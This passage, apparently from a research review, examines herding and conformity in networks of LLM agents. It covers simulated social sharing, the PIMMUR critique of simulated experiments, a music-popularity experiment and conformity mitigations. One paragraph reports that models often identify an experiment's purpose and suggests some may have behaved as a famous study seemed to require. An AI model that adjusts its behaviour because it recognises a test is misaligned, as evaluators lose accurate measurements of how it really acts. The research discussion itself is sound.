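*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the number of contacts who had shared a post also affected whether an agent shared it on a simulated social network. An agent almost never shared a post when two of its ten contacts had, but did so far more often when 20 of 100 had. If agents behave this way, a minority option can spread more easily in a population where everyone sees many others. In the Asch study, however, ten other participants had about the same effect as five, so the effect of numbers probably depends on the task.

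### Does herding survive conversation?

Some apparent herding may come from how researchers present the crowd's views. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reviews 576 simulated social experiments with language models and repeats five of them under stricter conditions. In one of the five original experiments, a model saw how many peers chose each answer to a question and could then change its own answer. In the new version, the model had to work out what its peers thought by talking to them, and its odds of switching to their answer were lower by a factor of about 1.5 over 2,152 questions.

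This objection applies most directly to experiments that state an invented majority in the prompt, as conformity tests usually do. It is weaker against the music experiment, where the counts came from earlier agents' choices. *The PIMMUR Principles* accepts influence through a shared environment as genuine interaction. The bandit agents of Jha and colleagues also saw what real peers had done. In any case, a displayed count is a realistic signal for software agents, which may well choose tools or files by download numbers.

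The rerun used only GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly weak model, and a conversation conveys a majority less clearly than a number does. The effect could therefore be smaller because the model received a weaker signal, rather than because it was less prone to follow the majority.

The same review's second objection, that models can often identify an experiment's purpose, is harder to dismiss for the music experiment. Given only the instructions of the 576 experiments, six recent models identified the purpose 65% of the time, and about 84% of the time for experiments on conformity and peer influence. Music Lab is famous, so some models may have recognised it and behaved as it seemed to require. If stronger models recognise it more often, this could explain part of the link between capability and herding. Hashemi and colleagues did not test for this.

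*The PIMMUR Principles* criticizes only studies that use models to learn about human society. Its criticism does not apply to the main question of Jha and colleagues and of Hashemi and colleagues, which is how populations of models behave. It does weaken the comparison between models and people in the music experiment.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that telling agents not to follow the crowd makes them ignore peers who are right as well as peers who are wrong. Having agents work out their own answers before they see anyone else's avoids this problem on tasks they can solve by reasoning, such as arithmetic. But in a bandit problem, agents can't work out the payoff of an untried arm by reasoning, so at least one of them still has to try it.
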